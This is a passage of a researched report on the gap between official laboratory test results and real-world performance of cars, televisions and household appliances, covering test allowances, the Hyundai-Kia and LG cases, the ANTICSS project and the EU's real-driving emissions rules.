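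The 13-gram difference excludes anything makers gained on the track or from a light test car, because TNO used the makers' official weight and resistance values. TNO could explain only part of the difference, because outsiders found it very hard to reproduce how the makers prepared the car.

### Why stop-start systems did better in the test

A stop-start system switches the engine off when the car stands still. It saves fuel on the road too, but the amount depends on how often the car stops. The NEDC covered only 10.9 km in 1,180 seconds, and the car stood still for 267 of those seconds, or 23% of the time.

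Ligterink and colleagues assume that an idling diesel car burns about half a litre an hour. Switching the engine off for all 267 seconds that the car stands still in the test would therefore save about 0.037 litres, or 0.34 litres per 100 km. A small diesel uses perhaps 4 to 6 litres over that distance. On a 50 km motorway trip with one minute of standing still, switching the engine off would save less than 0.02 litres per 100 km.

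Stop-start is useful, and a driver in heavy city traffic may save more fuel with it than the test suggests. But the test gave makers a reason to prefer it to improvements such as better aerodynamics, which save the most fuel at high speed, even though the average European driver covers a quarter to half of their distance on motorways.

### The gap from 2001 to 2017

*From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), the sixth in a series of ICCT studies, combined 15 sets of records covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from drivers who log their fuel use on websites such as Germany's Spritmonitor.de, from company fuel cards, and from road tests by car magazines and motoring clubs. On average, real-world CO2 emissions were about 8% above the official value for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017.

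Official emissions fell 30% over the same period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. If the gap is added back, emissions on the road fell only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams.

Spritmonitor.de's results agreed well with those of a German household survey designed to be representative, even though drivers who log their fuel may not be typical. Faster driving alone doesn't explain the growing gap either. A Swiss motoring club tested about 20 popular models a year, driving each for some 3,000 km in the same style, and the gap between its results and the official figures grew by about 35 percentage points in two decades. The gap also tended to jump when a maker launched a new generation of a model, which is when a new official test takes place.

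The growth of the gap is more certain than its size in any one year. When the Spanish website km77.com lowered the top speed on its test route, the average gap shrank by 18 points for the 20 cars it had tested at both top speeds.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap came from test allowances. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that the resistance values from the coast-down run account for more than a third of it and tolerances in the laboratory for more than half, which leaves little for anything else. Ligterink and colleagues found four causes of similar size:

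- differences in weather, driving and weight;
- equipment that the test left out, such as air conditioning;
- optimized testing; and
- technology that worked best in the NEDC.

Ligterink and colleagues found that only the contributions of optimized testing and NEDC-specific technology had grown since 2007. Carmakers' choices therefore explain most of the increase in the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, even if they explain only about half of the gap itself. The researchers also point out that the gap was small in earlier years only because the errors in an unrealistic test happened to roughly cancel out.

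The gap stopped growing after 2015. By then carmakers had met that year's CO2 target and may have used up most of the allowances. Closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal may also have deterred them.

### Hyundai and Kia

American regulators were stricter about the coast-down run. According to ICCT (2015), the EPA had forced several carmakers to act after measuring their cars' resistance and finding that it differed from the declared values. Britain's Committee on Climate Change (2015) noted that nobody in Europe officially rechecked the results under real conditions.

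*Hyundai-Kia, the EPA, and 100 Million Reasons to Take Fuel Economy Seriously* (Cooke, 2014) recounts that EPA noticed a discrepancy in Hyundai's and Kia's fuel economy figures during its regular audits in 2012. Further tests, some by the companies alone and some jointly with EPA, confirmed it. That November the companies lowered the ratings of many of their 2011, 2012 and 2013 models and, according to the Department of Justice, set up a programme to reimburse owners for the extra fuel.

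In November 2014, Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100 million, which the government called the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The settlement covered nearly 1.2 million vehicles, many of them overrated by one or two miles per gallon, according to *Hyundai, Kia to pay $100 million over fuel economy suit* (2014). The companies also gave up 4.75 million greenhouse gas credits, which carmakers earn by beating the American standards (Autoblog, 2014). EPA valued the credits at about $200 million. The penalty and the credits together come to about $250 a vehicle.

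The government alleged that the companies had cherry-picked data and used resistance figures that were too low. No court decided whether they had broken the law. In the consent decree published by EPA (2014), the companies denied the violations and said their coast-down testing had followed the rules.

The case still gives some idea of what was legal. A maker may fit good tyres and choose a calm day if the procedure allows it, but the resistance it reports must match that of its actual cars. EPA could enforce this because it measured cars itself.

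### A new test and its starting point

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), first for new models and a year later for all new cars. The average speed rose from 33 to 46.5 km/h, and the share of time spent standing still fell to 13%. The WLTP also requires a higher test weight, sets tighter rules for tyres and corrects the result for any charge taken from the battery.

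These changes removed several allowances. *From NEDC to WLTP* (Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues, 2017), written for the Joint Research Centre, estimated that an ordinary petrol or diesel car would emit on average 21% more CO2 in the WLTP than in the NEDC.

Other allowances remained, and some grew. The new speed profile has more speed changes, so a skilled driver can save up to 13% of the braking losses instead of 3%. The procedure calculates gear changes from each car's engine data, which makers can adjust. Before the procedure's introduction, Ligterink and colleagues warned that a maker might recommend a higher tyre pressure in the owner's manual and then test the car at that pressure.

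The changeover also gave makers a temporary reason to want high figures. Their CO2 targets were based on the NEDC, and the EU had to convert them without making them stricter or looser. Until then, authorities used a computer simulation to translate each car's WLTP result into an NEDC one. As Tsiakmakis and colleagues explain, the EU would then use each maker's averages for 2020 to set its target for 2021 and later years:

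WLTP target = WLTP average × (NEDC target / NEDC average)

If a carmaker's NEDC average exactly meets its target of 95 grams per kilometre and its WLTP average is 115 grams, its new target will be 115. If it can raise the WLTP average to 120 on paper, its new target will be 120. It can then return to 115 the following year and appear to have cut emissions by 5 grams per kilometre without improving any of its cars.

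A maker would gain more by declaring a WLTP value above the one it had measured than by running the test badly. The European Commission (2017) required the simulation to use data from the WLTP tests, so a worse test would tend to raise the NEDC average too, and the two increases would partly cancel out. Declaring a higher value would mean higher taxes on the maker's cars and a less attractive fuel label in the meantime. The formula shows that makers had this incentive, but not how many acted on it.

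### Plug-in hybrids and assumed electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for longer trips. Its official CO2 value depends on the utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume takes place on battery power. If the factor is *u*, the official value is roughly:

*u* × (emissions on battery power) + (1 − *u*) × (emissions with the battery depleted)

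Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits no CO2 on battery power and 150 grams per kilometre otherwise. If the official test assumes that 80% of the distance is driven on battery power, the car's official value is 30 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on battery power, the car emits 105 grams per kilometre, or 3.5 times as much. This gap comes from the assumption about the owner, so it can arise even if the manufacturer does nothing to prepare the car for the test.

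The assumption was already doubtful when the EU adopted the new test. Ligterink and colleagues had reported that plug-in hybrids in the Netherlands used 2.5 to 3 times as much fuel as their official figures. Yet Tsiakmakis and colleagues expected the WLTP to raise the official values for other cars but leave the average for plug-in hybrids unchanged. A larger battery lowers the official value further by extending the electric range, even if the owner never plugs the car in.

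### What the on-board meters recorded

Since 2021 new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records the fuel and electricity they use and the distance they travel. Workshops read the meters during servicing, and inspectors have also done so since 2023, unless the owner objects. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed the records of about 8 million cars:

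| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids: real CO2 above official value | Plug-in hybrids: real CO2 above official value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

Data from the meters address an objection that carmakers had made to ICCT's earlier work. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes their European association, ACEA, as saying that the data from drivers were "not fully representative" and that the meters were the only official source. The meters have since shown a larger gap than the 11% to 12% found in Spritmonitor.de data for the same years.

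The results for the newest cars are less certain. The data covered 41% of the petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, and cars that visit a workshop early may be driven more than most. This could affect the small rise from 18% to 19%, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference for plug-in hybrids.

For plug-in hybrids registered in 2024, the gap was even wider. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports average emissions of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against an official figure of 24. A year earlier, the figures were 138 and 28. They come from an analysis of 220,000 cars by Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for electric cars.

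Real emissions have fallen since 2018, but mainly because people bought more battery electric cars. Díaz and colleagues estimate that for cars with an engine, including plug-in hybrids, official average CO2 emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by only 1%.

### How the EU has changed the rules

The EU scheduled corrections to the utility factor for 2025 and 2027. These will raise the official CO2 values of plug-in hybrids, making it harder for carmakers to use these cars to meet their targets. According to The Next Web, carmakers want the EU to cancel the 2027 correction, and the Council, which represents national governments, is due to debate it. The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026) reported similar calls in February for a suspension or delay.

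EU law also requires the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether it can use the meter data to adjust each maker's CO2 result from 2030. If a maker's gap grew, its result would get worse, so it would gain nothing by improving only the laboratory figure. The adjustment would not remove the existing gap. Díaz and colleagues argue that the adjustment could start in 2027.

According to the European Commission, national authorities must now test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 values. This resembles the American check that caught Hyundai and Kia. Under the Euro 7 rules, new models will also have to send their meter data to the maker wirelessly, so regulators should no longer have to wait for a car's first service.

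### Did the makers just follow the rules?

The makers' legal defence is fairly strong for most of the NEDC allowances. Regulators wrote the procedure and left its limits loose for years. They also knew about the problem. Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* (2013) describes a study the Commission published in late 2012, which found that up to a third of the official CO2 reduction might be illusory. A maker that did not use the allowances would have had to spend more on its cars or risk a penalty, while its competitors sold cars with better figures.

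Makers also argue that no single number can represent all driving. SMMT, Britain's carmakers' association, makes this point in its *New Car CO2 Report 2016* (2016), which calls laboratory tests a "crucial benchmark" for comparing cars. The need for a benchmark is a good reason to have a laboratory test, but it doesn't justify optimizing cars for it. Buyers can compare two cars fairly only if both makers prepared them equally well for the test. TNO's later results were higher than the official values, and the gap varied by about 10 grams per kilometre from car to car, which is enough to put two similar models in the wrong order.

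The published figures were wrong even when carmakers followed the test procedure. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption cost the average buyer of a new car about €400 a year in unexpected fuel, and they cite an estimate that it cost 11 European countries about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016.

Makers of plug-in hybrids can fairly say that regulators chose the utility factor and that owners decide whether to charge. But meter readings have now shown how far the old factor was from actual use, so makers that ask the EU to cancel the correction are trying to keep a rule they know is inaccurate.

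## Televisions and appliances that save energy mainly during the test

Makers of televisions and appliances also compete on official laboratory results. A label in the shop shows how much energy a model used in a standard test, and some governments ban models that use too much. These products don't have engines to protect or drive up hills, so they help show whether the problem with car tests was specific to cars.

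### A ten-minute video clip

A television's power use depends partly on what it is showing, so laboratories all play the same ten-minute clip, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, explains in *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected* how the U.S. Department of Energy used the clip in its official test. The result appeared on the yellow EnergyGuide label and decided whether a model qualified for the Energy Star label and met California's efficiency standard.

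The test clip has much shorter scenes than ordinary television, so the picture changes quickly almost all the time. Some sets have motion-detection dimming, which lowers the screen's brightness when the picture changes quickly. These sets stay dim during the test but may dim much less often in a living room.

The laboratory also tests the set in its factory settings, with energy-saving features on. These usually include automatic brightness control, which adjusts the screen to the light in the room. If the set turns these features off when a viewer switches from the "Normal" picture to "Sports" or "Vivid", it uses more electricity, but the test result does not reflect the increase.

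### The dispute over Samsung's motion lighting

On 1 October 2015, two weeks after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the Guardian reported that some Samsung televisions in Europe used less energy in official test conditions than in ordinary viewing. ComplianTV, an EU-funded research group, had taken the measurements. According to What Hi-Fi?, the BBC reported that one Samsung set's power draw fell from 70 watts to about 39 within a minute of the start of the test.

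Samsung (2015) replied the same day that the cause was "motion lighting", its name for motion-detection dimming. The company had introduced it in 2011, described it in the manuals and switched it on by default. It said the feature worked "both in the lab and at home" and turned off only if the customer changed the display settings or viewing mode.

This reasonably answered the charge that the televisions recognized the test. A feature that responds to any fast-moving picture is more like a car's thermal window than Volkswagen's software. But Samsung did not say how much energy the feature saved with ordinary programmes. The Guardian's evidence was also incomplete. International Business Times' *Samsung denies its TVs use Volkswagen-style device to cheat energy-efficiency tests* points out that the newspaper did not explain what its "real-world viewing conditions" were.

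### What NRDC measured in 2016

NRDC noticed the same behaviour during a 2015 study of ultra-high-definition televisions, when the power use of some sets fell sharply within the first minute of the test clip. With its consultant, Ecos Research, it then tested one LG, two Samsung and one Vizio television in a laboratory. The researchers played the official clip and their own clip, which had more typical scene lengths. They also checked 21 models in shops to see whether changing the picture setting turned off the energy-saving features.

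Motion-detection dimming cut the LG set's power use by 58% with the official test clip but by only 13% with the typical one. If the set used 100 watts without dimming, it would use 42 watts in the test and 87 watts with typical programmes, about twice as much. The difference was smaller on the Samsung sets.

Energy use also depended on the settings. One Samsung model used 142 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year when NRDC tested it with the official clip and every feature on. It used 228 kWh with automatic brightness control off, and 329 kWh with motion lighting also off. The official test did not include high dynamic range, a newer format with brighter highlights. With a clip in that format, the television used 389 kWh.

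On most of the recent Samsung, LG and Vizio models, changing the main picture setting turned off the energy-saving features with little or no on-screen warning. NRDC estimated that this would cost American buyers $1.2 billion over the life of their sets, assuming a third of owners of newer, larger models from the three makers changed the setting.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Is your flat-screen TV gulping more electricity than advertised?* reports the manufacturers' replies. LG was confident that its products were "being tested properly" and saved energy in real use. Samsung said the ratings reflected the factory picture settings, which most consumers did not change. Vizio did not respond. The Consumer Technology Association, the industry trade body, attacked NRDC's scientists personally. An analyst at Display Daily, however, thought LG and Samsung's conduct was widely seen as "sharp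 practice", though not illegal.

Later evidence counts against Samsung's claim about its customers. *Reality TV* (Preiser, Seminario and Hardy, 2024) cites a consumer study in which only 22% of participants had kept both the default picture and automatic brightness control. If this single study is roughly right, NRDC's assumption that a third of owners changed the setting was conservative.

NRDC conceded that the makers' actions "may not be illegal" but accused them of bad faith. Samsung told NRDC that it would stop turning off the energy-saving features when users slightly adjusted the contrast or brightness. The makers NRDC spoke to agreed, to varying degrees, to update the software on new sets.

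### Rewriting the American television test

Preiser and colleagues describe how the American test changed. They have a stake in the new method, since they work for the alliance that funded it and the company that developed it. Their main criticism of the old test is that a maker could get a good score by shipping a television with a dim default picture, even if most buyers then brightened the picture.

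The new method adds high-dynamic-range clips and tests each set in three picture settings. A camera measures the brightness of the whole screen while a video plays. The developers also proposed power limits that rise with brightness, so that a maker would gain nothing by choosing a dimmer default setting.

The trade association that had attacked NRDC helped turn the method into an industry standard, and the Department of Energy and EPA adopted it. By 2024 the European Commission was evaluating it.

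### Refrigerators that responded to test conditions

The clearest example of a product reacting to its test is a refrigerator. In 2006 the American consumer organization Consumers Union found that some LG models with French doors used less energy than it had predicted (Consumers Union, 2010). The official test ran at 90 °F (32 °C) with the doors closed. When the refrigerators' sensors detected these conditions, they turned off a heater in the door seal. Few kitchens are that hot, so owners would rarely get the saving. The Department of Energy later dealt with the problem, and an amendment to its refrigerator test included language against circumvention (U.S. Department of Energy, 2014).

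A regulator became involved in a similar case in Australia. LG had labelled a side-by-side refrigerator as using 738 kWh a year, but the consumer magazine Choice measured 876 kWh, or 19% more, according to Avenell. Choice explains in *LG fridges* that the label relied on an energy-saving mode that switched on under certain conditions, including those of the energy test. The mode could also save energy while the owner was on holiday, although it made the freezer's temperature fluctuate.

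Choice said the mode broke the Australian test standard and that LG knew such modes were not allowed. According to Dynamic Business, LG's marketing director in Australia told a radio programme that the company did not deliberately break the law.

The regulator, the ACCC, was concerned that LG might have misled the public. In 2010 it accepted an undertaking that a court could enforce, so no court had to decide what LG had intended. LG agreed to:

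- keep open its offers of compensation to buyers;
- disable any energy-saving feature during testing;
- test at least one unit from each new family of refrigerators, washing machines, dryers and dishwashers before sale; and
- test at least ten television models a year.

According to Algar, buyers could either claim a rebate (A$295 or A$331.20, depending on the label) or return the refrigerator for a refund or a replacement without the energy-saving mode.

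### The European ban on detecting a test

The EU sets minimum efficiency requirements for household products in its ecodesign regulations and has a separate regulation for energy labels. The 2017 labelling regulation forbids manufacturers from including software or hardware that automatically alters a product's performance in test conditions. Ecodesign regulations published since 2019 also ban products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" that automatically change their performance during the test to get a better result.

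The ecodesign clause therefore applies only to a product that detects a test and reacts automatically, with the aim of getting a better declared value. It is narrower than the older rules for cars, which do not mention recognizing a test. The clause would probably cover a refrigerator that turned off a heater when it detected a hot room with closed doors, if an authority could show that the aim was a better declared value. It probably would not cover a television that dims whenever the picture changes quickly, unless someone could show that its maker had designed the feature to detect the test clip.

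### The ANTICSS experiments

After the diesel scandal, the EU funded the ANTICSS project to find out whether manufacturers manipulated tests of household products in similar ways. It ran from 2018 to 2021 with 19 partners, including market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. The partners consulted 278 experts, collected 39 suspicious cases and kept 18 of them, according to Oeko-Institut's *ANTICSS Final Report* (2021).

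The project defined circumvention more broadly than the law did. It said a maker circumvents a test by designing a product or writing test instructions so that the product behaves differently, and scores better, specifically in the test. This includes products that detect the test, products that laboratory staff must alter by hand, and products that are efficient only for a short time after the owner starts using them.

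The project used the term "jeopardy effect" for exploiting a weak standard. The product behaves the same way in the test and at home, but the conditions that produce the good result rarely occur at home. One example is a refrigerator display that turns off only after the door has stayed closed for 24 hours. The door is never opened during the test.

Because a standard test can't reveal circumvention, the partners changed one suspicious condition slightly and kept the rest the same. If the result changed by more than the measurement tolerance in EU law and nobody could explain why, they treated the product as suspect. They did not check whether laboratories could reproduce their modified tests, so a small difference would have been weak evidence of circumvention.

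They tested 24 models. They classed one as circumvention and five as "borderline", their term for a model in which a test confirmed a jeopardy effect. The table shows four of these six models:

| Product | What helped it in the test | Standard test | Modified test or calculation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Laboratory staff removed or rearranged racks and baskets | 16 place settings, 47 watt-hours each | 12 place settings, 61 watt-hours each | Circumvention |
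| Washing machine | It used less energy at the two loads in the test | 0.55 kWh at 5 kg, 0.81 kWh at 10 kg | 0.95 kWh at 6 kg | Borderline |
| Oven | Laboratory staff removed the shelf guides | 71 litres | 62 litres | Borderline |
| Refrigerator | Its display was off | 169 kWh a year | 186 kWh a year | Borderline |

The dishwasher's maker gave the instructions for removing the racks only to laboratories. An owner who left the racks in place could wash a quarter fewer dishes per cycle, using almost the same energy. The oven's manual included a yoghurt recipe that required removing the shelf guides. Under the standard, the recipe made the guides inessential, so the laboratory had to remove them before measuring the oven's volume. A second oven had the same problem.

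For the refrigerator, the partners measured the display at 2.1 watts and assumed the owner was at home for 345 days a year. That adds about 17 kWh a year, enough to lower the model by one energy class. The dishwasher and oven in the table would have stayed in the same energy class.

The sixth model was an oven whose eco mode let the temperature fall from 190 °C to 89 °C while the laboratory was measuring energy use. The oven held the set temperature during a later, separate temperature measurement. The partners assumed that the eco mode would also let the temperature fall in a kitchen. If so, the energy saving is real, but the oven won't stay at 190 °C for a cook who expects that temperature for an hour.

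These results don't show how common such products are, because the partners deliberately chose suspicious models. Their estimate of the energy lost, between 395 and 5,982 terajoules a year, is also weak. Television dimming accounts for half of the lower figure and two thirds of the higher one, yet the project did not class any of the televisions it tested as circumvention or even borderline. Even the higher figure is about 1.7 terawatt-hours. Oeko-Institut cites an estimate that ordinary non-compliance, such as wrong labels, wastes far more energy, roughly equal to the electricity that Sweden and Hungary use together.

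### Proving intent

The television results show how hard it is to prove that a product was designed for its test. One of the three sets in the main dimming experiment dropped from about 95 watts to 85 during the first 100 seconds of the official clip. Its maker said the feature would react to any fast-moving content, such as sport. The laboratory believed that pictures never changed that fast in real life, so the feature responded only to the test in practice. The project could not prove this. NRDC had found that even a football game had longer scenes than the test clip, which supports the laboratory's view but does not show what the designers intended.

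The maker had also declared 110 watts on the label, although the set used only 85 in the test. It said the difference was a safety margin for variation between units. A company that had designed the dimming to get a better label would probably have declared the lower figure.

The washing machine was just as ambiguous. It used much more energy for 6 kg of laundry than for 10 kg, which is hard to explain unless someone had tuned it to the test loads of 5 and 10 kg. The partners did not establish whether owners also saved energy when they washed about 5 or 10 kg, which would make the case borderline, or whether a sensor detected the exact test load, which would make it circumvention.

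Slashdot's *Domestic Appliances Guzzle Far More Energy Than Advertised, Says EU Survey* quotes a letter, seen by the Guardian, in which the Swedish Energy Agency's laboratory reported televisions that "clearly recognize the standard film". One way to check this would be to play such a television another video with equally frequent cuts. If it dimmed only for the official test clip, motion could not be the reason.

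No court is known to have ruled that the maker broke the law in any of these television and appliance cases. Even the dishwasher, the only model that ANTICSS classed as circumvention, did not clearly violate the European ban, because laboratory staff altered it by hand and it did not detect that it was being tested. Oeko-Institut acknowledges that misusing test instructions in this way was not illegal at the time. The project recommended extending the ban to such cases. It also recommended giving modified tests a legal basis, because authorities could not use results from those tests to prove that a product broke the rules.

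## Europe's on-road emissions test and its results

The EU made variation part of the official emissions test for cars, although modified tests have no legal force for household products in Europe. Since 1 September 2017, new models have had to pass a real-driving emissions (RDE) test on public roads as well as a laboratory test.

The RDE rules set ranges for the weather, the route and the driving style, and a car has to meet the emission limits on any trip within them. The test has no fixed speed profile, whereas the NEDC used the same 1,180-second profile every time, so carmakers knew it in advance.

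### A test drive, step by step

The testers start by fitting a PEMS to the car. Its analysers measure the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, a flow meter measures how much exhaust leaves the tailpipe, and a satellite receiver records the car's position and speed.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) contains the conditions for cars approved under Euro 6e, a late stage of the Euro 6 standard. Several of them remove allowances that makers had used in the old fuel consumption test:

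- The car must have covered at least 3,000 km, with the tyres and tyre pressure that its maker recommends.
- It may carry up to 90% of its permitted load.
- Testers use the air conditioning as an owner would and can choose any ordinary driving mode.
- For a cold-start test, the car first stands with its engine off for 6 to 72 hours.

The trip combines urban, rural and motorway driving in roughly equal shares and takes 90 to 120 minutes. The driver must not try to make the car pass or fail by driving in an extreme way.

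The ordinary test range is 0 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 700 metres. An "extended" range widens these limits to −7 to 35 °C and 1,300 metres, and a correction factor lowers the emissions results recorded in those conditions. For models approved under later steps of Euro 6e, the upper temperature limits are a few degrees higher.

Testers can't control the traffic, so they find out only afterwards whether the trip was valid. They use the recorded data to check whether the driver accelerated too hard or too gently and whether the route climbed too much. According to DieselNet's *EU*, an overview of the RDE rules, they also divide the trip into overlapping windows. In enough of these windows, the car's CO2 emissions per kilometre must be close to its result in the WLTP, the current laboratory test.

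A maker can group versions of a car with similar engines and exhaust treatment into a family and test only some of them. A family of 20 emission types needs at least five cold-start tests and two hot-start tests. The maker presents one representative car, and the approval authority chooses the others. The technical service has to drive at least half of the tests, and another operator may drive the rest while the service watches.

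### From readings to a result

For each second of the trip, software multiplies the NOx concentration by the exhaust flow to get the mass emitted. It then adds up these masses and divides the total by the distance driven. A car that emits 8 grams of NOx over 80 km has a raw result of 100 milligrams per kilometre.

The testers then adjust the raw result if the trip was much more demanding than the laboratory test:

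*M* = *m* × *RF*

Here *m* is the raw result and *M* is the final one. The evaluation factor *RF* depends on how the car's CO2 emissions per kilometre on the trip compare with those in the WLTP. *RF* is 1 unless the trip's CO2 emissions exceed the WLTP figure by more than a threshold, which is 20% to 30% depending on the version of the rules. Above that threshold, *RF* falls below 1 and lowers the NOx result.

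The adjustment is made because an engine that works much harder usually produces more NOx. But it also favours cars with low laboratory CO2 values. The average petrol or diesel car already emits 18% to 19% more CO2 than its official value, so it may come close to the lower threshold in ordinary driving.

Before the rules changed in 2018, testers could choose between two methods, both more complicated. One divided the trip into windows and used only those that counted as normal driving. The other sorted the data by the power at the wheels and adjusted the result accordingly.

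The final result must stay within the limit for both the whole trip and its urban part, so a maker cannot offset high emissions in the city with low ones on the motorway.

### The conformity factor

The laboratory NOx limit for a Euro 6 diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. On the road, the EU multiplied this limit by a conformity factor, which it has lowered in steps:

| Stage | Start for new models | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
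|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d, as first adopted | planned for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Euro 6d, as applied | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The factor of 1.5 never took effect, because the EU replaced it with 1.43 in 2018. Since Euro 6e, the EU has called the extra 10% an error margin.

### Measurement error, lead time or a looser limit

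The Commission said it needed the factor because road measurements are less certain than laboratory ones. Without an allowance, a car that emitted 75 milligrams per kilometre might fail because the instruments read 85. The allowance also lets some cars pass that emit more than the limit.

Measurement error explains less than half of the first allowance. That allowance, a factor of 2.1, let cars emit 88 milligrams per kilometre more than the limit of 80. The 2016 rules set the later factor at 1.5 and treated the additional 0.5, or 40 milligrams, as the margin for error. The remaining 48 milligrams of the first allowance needed another justification.

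The Commission defended the factors in 2019 on the grounds of lead time, arguing that lower ones would impose an undue burden on makers that had already designed cars for the earlier rules, according to a European Parliament summary. This argument is fairly good for the test procedure, because the EU published the first factors less than a year and a half before they took effect. It is weaker for the limit itself, which legislators adopted in 2007, ten years before the road test began.

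Transport & Environment's *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’* argues that governments pressured the Commission and turned a small allowance for error into permission to exceed the limit. Eleven national governments did oppose a stricter proposal in 2015. This argument is convincing for the factor of 2.1 but less so for 1.43, which the Commission presented as the margin for error alone.

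The estimated error has since shrunk. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) concluded in 2020 that the margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.32, and a year later that 0.23 would be enough. The 2021 figure is based on over 550 tests, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New report on conformity factors for Real Driving Emissions*. Better instruments explain part of the reduction, so the later figures don't prove that the original margin was too large when the Commission set it.

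### The cities' case

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the first conformity factors, arguing that the Commission could not set on-road NOx limits looser than those in the Euro 6 law.

The court agreed in December 2018. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the judges held that only the legislators could change the Euro 6 limits, because the limits were an essential element of the law. They accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but thought this one was so large that the test could not show whether a car met the Euro 6 limit. They annulled only the part of the regulation that set the road limits, and left that part in force for a transitional period so that the EU could change the law.

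Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), the cities had no right to bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them. The lower court had thought that EU law prevented the cities from restricting cars that had passed the test. The Court of Justice held that this law governed the sale and approval of cars and did not stop a city from limiting traffic to reduce pollution.

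The cities lost, but the ruling confirmed that they could bar polluting cars from their streets. An advocate general, who advises the court, had sided with the cities in 2021, according to Courthouse News.

While the appeal was pending, the Commission tried to remove the legal doubt by proposing in June 2019 that the legislators themselves adopt the factors of 2.1 and 1.43, with a yearly review that could only lower them. Parliament voted 485 to 169, with 42 abstentions, for amendments to the proposal (European Parliament, *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)*, 2020). It wanted the factors to end by 30 September 2022. According to the Council of the European Union (2020), Parliament's reasoning was environmental, since cars would then have to meet the limit without any allowance for instrument error. The Council objected that portable instruments were still inaccurate.

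By April 2021 the two sides had not agreed. In 2023 the Commission lowered the margin to 0.10 in its own regulation and changed the calculation.

### Disclosing emission strategies to the authority

The legislation that introduced the road test also required manufacturers to describe their emission strategies to the approval authority, which brought Europe's disclosure rules closer to America's.

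European rules distinguish a base emission strategy, which is a car's ordinary way of controlling its emissions, from an auxiliary one, which replaces or modifies it under particular conditions. Reducing exhaust gas recirculation in very cold air would be an auxiliary strategy. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/xxx*, a draft from the third set of RDE rules, each maker had to describe its emission control hardware and software and declare that the car contained no defeat device other than those the law permits.

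The European Commission (2018) then introduced a common format for these documents and a common method for judging the strategies. It also deleted a confidentiality clause and left national authorities to decide who could see the full file.

The 2023 regulation requires carmakers to prepare a shorter set of documents that helps independent testers judge whether high emissions come from a disclosed strategy or possibly from a defeat device. Qualified third parties, other authorities and the Commission can request these documents. Cars approved under the later steps of Euro 6e must also signal through the ordinary diagnostic socket when an auxiliary strategy is running.

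Suppose a tester measures 300 milligrams of NOx per kilometre at 5 °C. If the car's signal shows that a documented emissions strategy is active, the tester can look up the strategy and ask why the authority accepted it. If the signal is off, the car may have a faulty part or an undisclosed device, and the authority can ask the maker whether either is the cause.

National authorities must also compile a shared list of the strategies they reject, which the Commission publishes by the end of March each year. This should make it harder for a manufacturer whose strategy is rejected in one country to get it approved by a more lenient authority elsewhere.

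The manufacturer still writes the documents and programs the signal, so a dishonest one could fail to disclose a device, as Volkswagen did in its American applications.

### NOx before and after the road test

The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) compares cars approved before and after the RDE rules. The Centre's researchers had tested 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015, all with the same RDE method. About a quarter had Euro 5 or early Euro 6 approvals, which required no road test, and the rest had passed one. The researchers chose models by technology, sales and manufacturer to represent the European market.

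Most of the older diesels emitted up to several grams of NOx per kilometre, although their laboratory limits were 180 or 80 milligrams. A car that emits 2 grams per kilometre is at 25 times the stricter limit. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the RDE rules met their NOx limits on the road. Petrol cars improved too, but by less.

Both groups were tested in the same way, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of official figures. The difference between the diesels is also far too large for instrument error to explain. But the older group contained only about 29 cars, some of them petrol, and the JRC is part of the Commission, which wrote the test. Cars also passed if they stayed below the limit multiplied by the conformity factor, so a Euro 6d-TEMP diesel could emit 150 milligrams per kilometre, nearly twice the laboratory limit, and still pass.

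The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the road test, because other changes were made at about the same time. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission can now test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, and countries must test cars already in use. Makers also knew after September 2015 that people were looking for defeat devices.

Still, the road test is probably the main reason for the drop in diesel NOx. A laboratory test alone would have left makers free to weaken the controls outside the laboratory, and some diesels had already kept NOx low on the road with existing equipment. The JRC says the rules forced makers to improve their exhaust treatment and keep it working in all the conditions the test covers. DieselNet likewise credits the test with much better compliance by diesels "under most operating conditions".

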